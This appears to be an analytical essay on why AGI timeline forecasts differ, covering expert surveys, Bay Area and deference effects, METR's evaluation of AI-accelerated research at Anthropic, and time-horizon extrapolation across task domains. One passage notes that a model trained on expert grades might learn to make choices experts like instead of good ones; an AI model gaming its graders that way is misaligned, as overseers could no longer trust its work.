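| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 60% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 50% |

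People at the AGI conferences gave a date eight to ten years earlier than the other groups did. This is unsurprising, because they had chosen to attend a conference on AGI when most AI researchers avoided the term, and Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to the view that the field should return to general intelligence.

But the groups differ in only part of the distribution. All four gave nearly the same year for a 10% chance, and the Greek researchers gave the earliest. Average dates were also almost identical for the AGI conferences (2073) and the most-cited authors (2072), because a few very late answers pull an average up. The groups disagreed much more about what would follow the milestone than about when it would be reached, and Karger and colleagues' survey also found more disagreement about what would follow.

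Response rates also varied a lot. At the conferences in the first two rows, which Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted, 65% and 49% of people replied, compared with 10% of the Greek researchers. Attendees of the AGI conferences sent 42% of all replies, which helps explain why the median for the whole survey was 2040, the same as theirs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, but only three then did, too few to show whether people who stayed silent expected later dates.

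A more recent survey suggests a similar divide still exists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI safety researchers, academics and engineers whether "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.86, while academics and engineers both averaged around 3. These answers are only indirect evidence of when respondents expect AGI, since someone who expects it in 2060 can still think it worth worrying about now. People who think AGI is too far away to worry about are also unlikely to become safety researchers, so a large difference was almost guaranteed.

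### Researchers from Asia and North America

Forecasts have differed most by geography. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast of researchers from Asia gave a 50% chance of this within 30 years, or by about 2046. Researchers from North America gave the same chance within 74 years, or by about 2090. A simple theory that people near AI hubs expect AGI sooner would not predict this, because the Bay Area is in North America.

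That 44-year gap is nearly twice as wide as the one between 2027 and 2050. The survey also can't show that living near Silicon Valley makes people more sceptical, because AI Impacts used the location of a person's undergraduate university as a stand-in for where they came from, and many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad. Someone who studied in Beijing and then worked for Google in California counted as Asian.

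It is also ten years old. In 2016 few researchers anywhere expected AGI soon, and the companies now at the centre of the hub were small or did not exist. Still, it shows that forecasts from equally qualified groups of researchers can be decades apart for reasons unrelated to how close they are to an AI company. A difference between the Bay Area and London, or between American and Chinese laboratories, could have the same unknown cause.

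### Residents of the Bay Area

In summer 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, surveyed Californians about AI. *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (Klaus and Baldassare, 2025) compares the Bay Area with the rest of the state. More than half of employed people in the Bay Area said that AI had changed their career path or focus, or was making them consider how it might affect their job prospects. Elsewhere in California, most said AI had not affected their careers or plans. Bay Area workers were also more likely to use AI every day at work and to say it had made them more productive.

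So the Bay Area does differ from the rest of California, and the difference extends well beyond people who build AI. But the survey had no question about AGI dates, and its results don't clearly show that Bay Area residents expect AGI soon. They were more likely than other Californians to expect AI use at work to increase, but less likely to think AI would mean fewer jobs. Someone who expected AI to outperform nearly every professional by 2030 would probably worry more about jobs. Bay Area residents were also more concerned about hallucinations (false statements that AI makes up) and about AI lowering the quality of work. They seem to have learned about the technology's faults as well as its strengths by using it daily.

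The survey also cannot separate the effect of living in the Bay Area from the effect of the jobs people do there. The region has unusually many software engineers, and an engineer in Fresno may use AI just as much as one in San Francisco.

### AI researchers outside the best-known companies

The heads of a few companies make the most widely reported forecasts, but most AI researchers work elsewhere. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they believe is the largest such survey. They suspected that "a few powerful voices" had given the public a distorted picture of the field. When asked to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3% of researchers gave an answer about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Researchers' views on which risks matter most were surprisingly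 close to the public's.

That supports the idea that people prominent in the AI debate are unrepresentative of the field. It doesn't show that 97% of researchers have long timelines, because a person can expect AGI in 2030 and still worry most about unemployment, surveillance or war. O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for dates and probabilities of catastrophe because they think such questions hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. LEAP's even split between uncertainty and disagreement suggests they have a point about headline medians, although asking for a full range of dates would solve much of the problem.

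### What a test of the hub explanation needs

A survey could test whether closeness to AI companies shortens timelines if it met four conditions:

1. Everyone answers the same question about AGI, with the same definition. Wording alone can move the answer by decades.
2. It includes enough people inside and outside the hub who do similar work. LEAP's 20 staff at the five companies are too few. Comparing them with the rest of the panel would reliably reveal only a gap larger than the one between experts and the public.
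3. It records what people believed before they moved, which separates influence from selection.
4. It records who has used unreleased models, which separates the influence of colleagues from private evidence.

None of these surveys meets all four conditions. The ones that come closest are:

| Survey | Asked when AGI would arrive | Compared the hub with elsewhere | Recorded beliefs before people moved |
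|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Yes | No | No |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Yes | No, only regions of education | No |
| LEAP | Yes, in 2026 | Only indirectly, by profession | Not yet, but it questions the same people repeatedly |
| Karger and colleagues | No, but asked about a similar scenario for 2030 | Only indirectly, with company staff and policy researchers combined | No |
| Klaus and Baldassare | No | Yes, among residents in general | No |

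LEAP could come much closer without a new survey. It plans to question the same people for at least three years and to repeat earlier questions. If it repeats the AGI question and some panelists have taken jobs at AI companies by then, it will have their forecasts from before and after the move. The obvious comparison would be with panelists who gave similar forecasts at the start and did not change jobs.

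Even then, a person might move because their timeline had already begun to shorten. It would be better to compare movers with people who turned down the same jobs, and better still with people kept away by chance, such as foreign researchers who have job offers in California but lose the visa lottery. If the winners' timelines shortened more than the losers', the move itself would be the likely cause. Asking a few hundred researchers the same question twice would tell us more about the hub than another one-time survey of thousands.

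## Testing whether closeness to AI companies shortens forecasts

Until someone runs such a survey, the evidence has to come from smaller episodes, such as the weeks an outside evaluator spent studying Anthropic and a poll about whose timelines people trust. Closeness to an AI company could shorten a person's timeline through four channels, and each would leave different traces:

| Channel | How it would shorten timelines | What it predicts |
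|---|---|---|
| Private information | People near the companies see unreleased models and internal measurements, and use the strongest tools every day | Outsiders' timelines shorten when a company reveals what its staff know |
| Selection | People who already expect AGI soon move to the hub | People who take jobs there already had shorter timelines than people who turned the jobs down |
| Social influence | People adopt the views of those they talk to and admire | Friends' and colleagues' dates cluster, and move together even in months without news |
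| Incentives | Equity, fundraising and status reward early dates | People give earlier dates in public than in private, and later ones after selling their shares |

All four can affect the same person. An engineer might join Anthropic because AGI seems close, try an impressive unreleased model, hear colleagues talk about AGI arriving in 2028, and own shares that gain value when investors also expect AGI soon.

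### What an evaluator saw inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team got an unusually close look at Anthropic's internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team talked to about 15 employees and read the results of staff surveys. The team also studied staff numbers, the computing power used for training, and the performance of Anthropic's models, including some unreleased ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list of the evidence, which includes forecasts of a future model's results. So some of Anthropic's staff can see predictions for the next model while the public is still judging the last one. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

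METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and point out where a redaction mattered, but it conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

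Outsiders miss part of the trend in AI progress. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Earlier in the year, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported outside estimates that even Mythos was on the existing trend of a public index of AI capabilities. A lasting acceleration looks more likely when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and METR judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

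News that progress has sped up could change a forecast much more than a few months' early access to a model would. Suppose someone thinks that, at the old pace, AGI will arrive in 24 years, in 2050. If they learn that the pace has doubled, and expect it to stay at that level, their date moves from 2050 to 2038, which is still eleven years after 2027. To reach 2027, they would have to expect the pace to keep rising.

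### How outsiders reacted

If private information affects forecasts, publishing some of it should change outsiders' forecasts, and METR's report did. According to Mowshowitz, many people reconsidered their timelines that month, including the AI Futures Project and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. The findings surprised people who follow AI professionally. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 15–30% this year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years.

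Most of these readers had seen METR's summary but not the private evidence. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not read the unredacted report. These readers were largely trusting METR, so the episode is evidence of deference as well as of private information. It also provides little evidence about the people with the longest timelines. LEAP's AGI survey closed in May, so we can't use it to tell whether the report would have moved the economists and policy researchers on its panel.

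Mowshowitz found it odd that anyone needed METR, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar acceleration. Outsiders discounted those statements until someone more independent had looked, probably because a company selling AI has an obvious motive to say its AI is improving fast.

Even people who have seen all the evidence disagree about what it shows. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

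Staff impressions are even weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their work, and the average answer in October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer, and recommended a bigger sample, among other changes.

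### Heavy users and casual users

Anyone can learn much of what people in the hub know about AI by paying to use the strongest public models, but few people do. OpenAI has more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or about one in eighteen, according to its figures in Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026). Far fewer people use coding agents, which write and run software on their own. American adults who use chatbots mostly look up basic information.

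Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, formerly an AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote in April of "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". One reason he gave is that many people tried a free version of ChatGPT some time ago and still judge AI by it. The software developer Simon Willison adds the example of ChatGPT's voice mode, which ran on a much older, weaker model than many users would guess and reported a knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Karpathy's other reason applies even to people who pay for the best models. Those who want advice or help with writing will notice only modest gains, because the biggest gains have been in technical work such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result and business customers pay well.

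Karpathy uses AI about as heavily as anyone. By March he had not written a line of code in months, according to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026). He said on another podcast that he spent 16 hours a day giving instructions to AI agents.

His account explains why both groups trust their own experience, but not whose experience is the better guide to AGI. Casual users judge AI by old models and everyday questions, while heavy users see the newest models doing the work those models do best. Neither everyday questions nor that work closely resembles an accountant's or a nurse's job. The hub and narrow-success explanations overlap here because the Bay Area is full of programmers, who see AI at its most impressive.

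If daily use of coding agents is what shortens timelines, short timelines should be common among programmers who use them, even far from California, but not among people in San Francisco who never do. A fairly inexpensive survey could test this.

It is getting harder to check whether heavy users of AI are right about their own productivity. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were declining to join its productivity experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thought its results understated the benefit, since the people who gain most from AI are probably the most reluctant to give it up.

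### Selection without any change of mind

A hub can fill up with people who have short timelines even if nobody there changes their mind. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 engineers expect AGI by 2030. AI companies hire 20% of those 200 but only 5% of the other 800, mostly because the others don't apply. That makes 40 hires from each group, so half of the new staff expect AGI by 2030, compared with a fifth of the original 1,000 engineers.

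The hiring rates are invented, but the early dates given at the 2012 AGI conferences are a real example of selection, since there were no frontier models or OpenAI shares at the time. Nobody can tell from such surveys how much selection contributes today, when AI companies also attract people who want an interesting job or a large salary.

### Counting the same opinion many times

When many people in the hub give similar dates, those dates may not be separate pieces of evidence. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who quote a timeline had worked one out for themselves, and that everyone's knowledge might come from the same ten or so people. Clarke worried that this would make people overconfident.

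Suppose you give AGI by 2030 a 10% chance, and you would double the odds if you heard that a well-informed friend expects it. If you heard this from five friends, you would double the odds five times, to 78%. But if all five took their view from the same podcast, you should double the odds only once, to 18%.

Statisticians describe the problem with an effective sample size, the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as reliable as that of the actual group:

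effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each forecaster's error has variance σ², the average of n correlated forecasts has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and the average of m independent forecasts has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

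| Correlation (ρ) | 10 forecasters | 50 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between forecasters (ρ) is 0.5, fifty of them are equivalent to about two independent forecasters, and adding 950 more makes almost no difference. The group's effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many forecasters it includes.

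ρ for AGI forecasts is unknown, because estimating it takes a record of forecasts and outcomes, and AGI will arrive at most once. Agreement alone doesn't show that ρ is high, because people also agree when they are all correct. The formula also applies to people with long timelines. LEAP had 339 experts in its 2025 surveys, and if reading the same newspapers and economic history gave their forecasts a correlation of only 0.1, they would be equivalent to about ten independent forecasters.

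### Whom people defer to

In October 2022 Clarke asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people often discuss AI risk, whom they deferred to on timelines. Ninety-one people named their first, second and third choices. Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reports that respondents most often named Cotra and themselves, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo was in the next group, with Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all well-known writers on AI risk.

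Even this short list overstates the number of independent sources. Clarke and a collaborator, McCaffary, thought Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar arguments, and so also counted them as a single cluster.

The respondents were volunteers from two websites, so they may not represent even those sites' readers. People may also like to think of themselves as independent. One commenter on the results admitted that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced even views that felt like the commenter's own.

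So people in this community do defer to a small number of others, but it is unclear whether this shortened their timelines, because the people they trusted disagreed with each other. Erdil took part in a discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo in November 2023, and later recalled that Cotra's timelines had been about a third as long as Erdil's own and Kokotajlo's about a tenth. A reader who deferred to Cotra would have expected AGI much later than one who deferred to Kokotajlo.

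Some of the same people shaped the reaction to METR's report four years later. Cotra published a post about it on 6 November that thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Four days later, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027. Christiano gave some alarmingly short forecasts the same month, and Mowshowitz wrote about all of them. There is nothing wrong with this, and comments usually improve a draft. But a reader who saw all four within a fortnight may have felt that evidence was accumulating, when much of what was new came from a single report.

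### Everyday life in San Francisco

Surroundings may also affect a forecast by changing what seems strange. *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles* (Oreskovic, 2026), a report on San Francisco, describes humanoid robots fighting in a former mattress showroom, billboards that urge employers to "stop hiring humans", and a café that names its drinks after tech companies. Oreskovic, who edits *Fortune*'s technology coverage, writes that things that once seemed preposterous are becoming mundane. People who are used to riding in driverless cars probably find a prediction of AGI by 2028 less strange.

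Still, Oreskovic describes a mood and gives no AGI forecasts from residents, before or after they moved there. Oreskovic also seems to have reacted to that mood with disorientation and some irony. The city's enthusiasm for technology is also much older than modern AI, so it can't by itself explain why timelines shortened when they did.

### Two colleagues at Epoch AI

People who share a workplace and study the same subject can still have very different timelines. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two researchers at Epoch AI, where everyone studies AI trends, recorded a conversation about why they disagreed. When asked how long it would take for economic growth to exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row, Erdil gave a median of about 35 years, while Barnett, who had also written the Metaculus question about general AI, gave 10 to 15.

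Barnett asked why Erdil, whose timelines had been getting shorter, didn't "update all the way". The argument, a common one in these discussions, is that forecasters who can tell which way they will move next should move now. Erdil replied that there had been too few revisions to show a bias. That seems right. A good forecaster's revisions shouldn't be predictable, but a few in the same direction can easily happen by chance, just as a fair coin sometimes lands heads three times in a row.

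Erdil and Barnett also compared the views they had held before studying AI. Erdil might have said that economic growth of 30% a year was about 200 years away, while Barnett would have said the late 21st century. Barnett suggested that they still differed because they had started with different views and learned the same things since. If so, a good part of the gap dated from before they were colleagues, and working together had not removed it.

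Barnett thought the two of them were at opposite ends of the range of views at Epoch, so most of their colleagues probably disagreed less. But both believed that AI will matter mainly by doing ordinary jobs across the economy, which Barnett called the standard view at Epoch. Working there may have influenced researchers' views of AI's effects more than their forecast dates.

Erdil has since joined Google DeepMind and now forecasts much earlier dates. In 2025 Erdil expected an AI that could do any remote job in about 30 years, around 2055. Erdil's median for full automation, which is if anything a harder milestone, is now 2040. Joining an AI company could have caused some of this change. But medians for distant dates move easily, and Erdil had already come down from 40 years to 30 while at Epoch, partly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than expected.

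Of the two, Erdil is the one who works for an AI company, but his median is still much later than Kokotajlo's. If employment at an AI company were the main influence on timelines, his should be earlier. In Patel's interview with them, their disagreement comes mainly from a technical question, whether AI can speed up AI research enormously without more computing hardware.

### Equity, fundraising and status

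A company that says AGI is three years away will find it easier to raise money and hire people who want to be part of it. Its employees may own shares. Early access to new models has also become a status symbol in AI circles, as Axios reported when OpenAI first offered its Sol model only to selected partners.

Sceptics have something to lose too. A professor may have spent a career on a rival approach to AI, and a commentator may have an audience that enjoys hearing about AI's failures. Economists who predict an economic transformation risk looking foolish to other economists. Almost any forecaster has a possible motive, so a motive alone is poor evidence that it changed the forecast.

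Comparing public and private statements gives better evidence, and Anthropic's August risk report makes this possible. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup of more than two seemed plausible. The public version was therefore more modest than the private one, which is the opposite of what hype would predict.

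Anthropic may also have had a motive for caution, since its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, a statement Cotra found in the document the company filed for its share sale. An investor could read it as a promise or a warning. All of this concerns the current speed of research, so it is only indirect evidence about whether Anthropic's leaders bias their forecast dates for AGI.

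Companies also choose which internal figures to release, and they have products to sell. Even if every published figure is accurate, outsiders see only a selection. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The evidence that METR found most informative remains redacted.

Forecasters and evaluators outside the companies have different incentives. The AI Futures Project wants to pause or pace the development of frontier AI, which is unlikely to raise the value of AI shares, although alarming forecasts do bring the project attention. METR gets access to AI companies' models and uses them for free. That gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, but doesn't obviously favour early dates over late ones, and METR has contradicted Anthropic in public.

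### Why a belief's origin doesn't show it is false

If a survey followed people who moved to San Francisco and found that their AGI timelines shortened by five years, even though they had learned nothing new about AI, their new forecasts could still be right. Many people believe that the Earth orbits the Sun only because a teacher told them so, and they are right.

Such a survey would show that their change of mind is no evidence for anyone else. A forecast is evidence of early AGI to the extent that the person would have been less likely to make it if AGI were far away. If lunchtime conversation would have led them to say 2028 whether AGI was near or far, readers should ignore the forecast. Someone who raised their probability of early AGI from 20% to 40% because of it should go back to 20%. Going down to 5% would be a mistake, because a worthless argument for early AGI is not evidence that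 AGI is far away. The same applies to a professor who says 2050 because colleagues would laugh at 2030.

A forecast's source matters most when the forecaster gives no reasons, as when a chief executive names a year in an interview. It matters much less when someone publishes a model and its data, since readers can check them. METR's report falls between these cases because readers can examine the benchmark results but not the redacted evidence.

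Private information is the best supported of the four channels, since METR's report surprised well-informed people and changed their AGI dates. Selection has some support from the old conference surveys and from Erdil and Barnett's different starting points. People clearly defer to one another, but it is much less clear that this shortens their timelines. The effect of incentives on AGI dates is mostly conjecture. Even private information would not move a typical LEAP panelist's forecast from 2050 to 2027, because twice the pace on well-specified tasks implies AGI next year only if those gains extend to other kinds of work or AI research keeps accelerating.

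## Judging how far success on one kind of task extends to others

On 20 November 2026, METR updated its time-horizon chart. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. METR had also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its own researchers' work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

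Both results come from the same study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Someone who expects AGI soon can read them as showing that judgment is improving a year or two behind coding, while someone who expects it later can conclude that the two are separate skills and that the companies know how to train only coding.

### Tasks that a computer can grade

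AI companies get much of their progress in coding and mathematics from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. This works best when the check is cheap, fast and hard to pass with a wrong answer. A program can run code against tests in seconds, but it can't quickly check the choice of a new research direction, which is Newsroom America's example of work that suits the method badly. It may take years to find out whether the choice was good. A company could pay experts to grade such choices, but experts are slow and expensive, and the model might learn to make choices the experts like instead of good ones.

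Benchmarks have the same bias. Testing every new model is practical only if scoring is automatic, so designers pick tasks with clear right answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its software tasks as much "cleaner" than real work. Models do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Since the tasks that are easiest to measure are also the easiest to train on, measured progress will tend to be faster than general progress.

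Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to estimate how far benchmark results run ahead of performance on real work, using data from OpenAI and Google on research tasks inside the two companies. The study compared time horizons, meaning the length of task a model can complete at a given reliability. At 80% reliability, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. For the best models of 1 September, Naam's benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, while the company figures work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The true gap may be smaller, because Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from a general index of capabilities rather than measuring it, and critics have objected that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible.

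Performance can be uneven even within one job. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some of the figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model. A forecaster who says that AI "can code" is therefore generalising from some coding tasks to others.

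### Moravec's paradox

Grading can't be the whole explanation, because anyone can see whether a flat-pack wardrobe stands up straight, yet building one has been far harder for machines than playing chess. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy can be hard for machines, and the reverse. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec explained it by evolution. He argued that seeing, walking and grasping feel effortless because natural selection has refined them over hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are not very good at it, so machines have less to match.

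In their 2025 conversation, Erdil and Barnett discussed how to tell which skills evolution has improved most. Erdil suggested looking at how much people differ in ability. Chess programs needed roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined to go from the level of a club player to that of a world champion. Human brains don't vary nearly that much in size or energy use, so evolution probably never optimised them for chess. People's sprinting speeds, by contrast, differ by far less than a factor of 100,000. Erdil expects skills at which nearly everyone is about equally good to be hard to automate.

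Erdil described this as a tendency with counterexamples, and conversation looks like a big one. Nearly everybody can hold a conversation, and people probably evolved to do it, but language models became fluent before they were good at competition mathematics. Barnett said he would have expected fluent conversation to be much harder for a machine before language models existed.

### Erdil's case and Barnett's reply

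Erdil thought the hard part of AGI was agency and common sense: making a plan, carrying it out competently and changing it when circumstances change. Most jobs depend on these abilities, but people hardly notice them because almost everyone has them. A Claude model had recently taken 72 hours to get out of Mt Moon, a cave near the start of a Pokémon video game, although it could have told a human player how to do it. When models went through the wrong door in a game, they often concluded that the game was broken. Barnett had watched Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, get stuck repeating the same steps because it couldn't find the way to the next page.

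Two puzzles by Colin Fraser, who tests the limits of language models, show the problem in tasks that need no pictures or long memory. In the first, one of several numbered files contains a password. Opening a file costs a dollar, and the model is told that if a file is empty, all the files with lower numbers are empty too. The password must be in the last file, since otherwise every file would be empty, but models opened files at random. In the second puzzle, the password is worth three dollars and is placed at random in one of ten files. Finding it takes 5.5 tries on average, for an average loss of $2.50, so the sensible choice is not to play, but models usually played.

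Erdil argued mostly from rates of improvement. In mathematics and programming, models had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best in the world at contests. Their agency had improved much more slowly, so there was no steep trend to extrapolate. Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens (word fragments) of records of AIs carrying out plans would be enough to fix the problem, but nobody had such records or a clear way to produce them.

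Barnett agreed with nearly every example but still expected AGI sooner, because models kept learning to do the things people found they couldn't do. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models went from little better than guessing to beating experts in about a year. AI had also succeeded in whole domains, starting with games such as Go in the late 2010s, then language in the early 2020s, and then mathematics and reasoning. Barnett reasoned that if only three or four domains were left, AGI might be ten to fifteen years away. Barnett also thought companies could get the missing data by recording people at work. They could train a model on the recordings until it sometimes succeeded, then improve it with reinforcement learning.

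Erdil replied that the three domains already solved had taken about nine orders of magnitude of extra computing power, or about three per domain. Erdil expected only about three more orders of magnitude by 2030, enough for one more domain, and guessed that that domain wouldn't be agency. Erdil also doubted that only one or two things were left, since someone could equally have said so in 2010, and each solved problem had revealed others that nobody had been paying attention to.

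Barnett thought they disagreed mainly about transfer learning, in which training on one kind of task improves performance on others. If transfer is strong, a modest amount of training on plans and errands would be enough, because the model has already learned so much about the world. If it is weak, companies would have to train each skill almost from scratch.

### Two dates from the same data

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AGI requires an AI to complete 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, in every domain. If the time horizon in a domain is now *h* hours and doubles every *d* years, then:

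years until the domain is ready = *d* × log₂(160 / *h*)

The time horizon for coding is 16 hours and doubles every four months. Reaching 160 hours requires a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings, which takes about 1.1 years. In the slowest domain, the horizon is 15 minutes and doubles once a year. Reaching 160 hours there requires a 640-fold increase, or 9.3 doublings, which takes about 9.3 years. Two forecasters who agree on all these measurements can therefore differ by eight years. Counting from December 2026, one who watches coding would forecast early 2028, and one who watches the slowest domain would forecast 2036.

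Because AGI requires ability in every domain, 2036 is the right forecast if growth rates stay the same. The forecaster who says 2028 needs a reason to expect the slow domain to speed up, such as strong transfer between domains or AI that automates AI research.

How far behind the slow domain is matters less than how fast it grows:

| Doubling time of the slow domain | Years until ready, from 15 minutes | Years until ready, from 1 hour |
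|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 7 months | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| 12 months | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| 20 months | 15.5 | 12.2 |

At 15 minutes, the slow domain is a factor of 64 behind coding. If it improved at the same rate, it would still reach each level only two years after coding did.

Growth rates are also what METR measures best, which helps when applying this formula to real data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the software data, allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, which take five months for coding in the example and 14 months for the slow domain.

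The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that two-minute software tasks are hardly easier for AI than thirty-minute ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If other domains work the same way, the slow domain will reach half an hour quickly and then slow down. A forecast based on its growth up to that point would give too early a date.

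### Time horizons outside coding

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is the best attempt to find out how fast other domains really grow. METR ran few new tests. It took nine existing benchmarks, measured or estimated how long their tasks take people, and fitted the same kind of curve that it uses for software:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 50%. Where METR had only an overall score for a benchmark, it assumed a β of 0.6, the average on its own software tasks. With that value, a model that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks succeeds at 35% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, a fifth of its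 50% horizon.

The results, for models up to early 2025, were:

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful figure | No meaningful figure |

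Computer use seemed to be improving but behind other domains. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or a delay of just under two years if each doubling takes four months. Some of the gap may have had little to do with intelligence. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

Models have since caught up with people on that benchmark. In *Introducing GPT-5.4* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model scored 75% on a corrected version of OSWorld, compared with 72% for people. But a typical OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes, so a model could outscore people on the benchmark and still be unable to run an office's accounts for a week.

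Progress in driving is much slower. At a doubling time of 20 months, a 640-fold improvement takes more than fifteen years. The comparison with coding is a bit unfair, because a coding agent that fails half the time can still be useful, while a car has to be reliable over thousands of journeys. On the other hand, driving doesn't require the delicate handwork that Barnett had in mind when he proposed assembling IKEA furniture as a test for robots. METR's evidence about robotics comes only from one company's cars, because it covered no physical skill besides driving and left a benchmark of simulated robot arms for future work.

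A time horizon doesn't mean much for some tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these results would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but METR rejected that estimate because a video's length is only weakly related to how hard the questions about it are. The price of a freelance programming job also turned out to be a poor guide to its difficulty.

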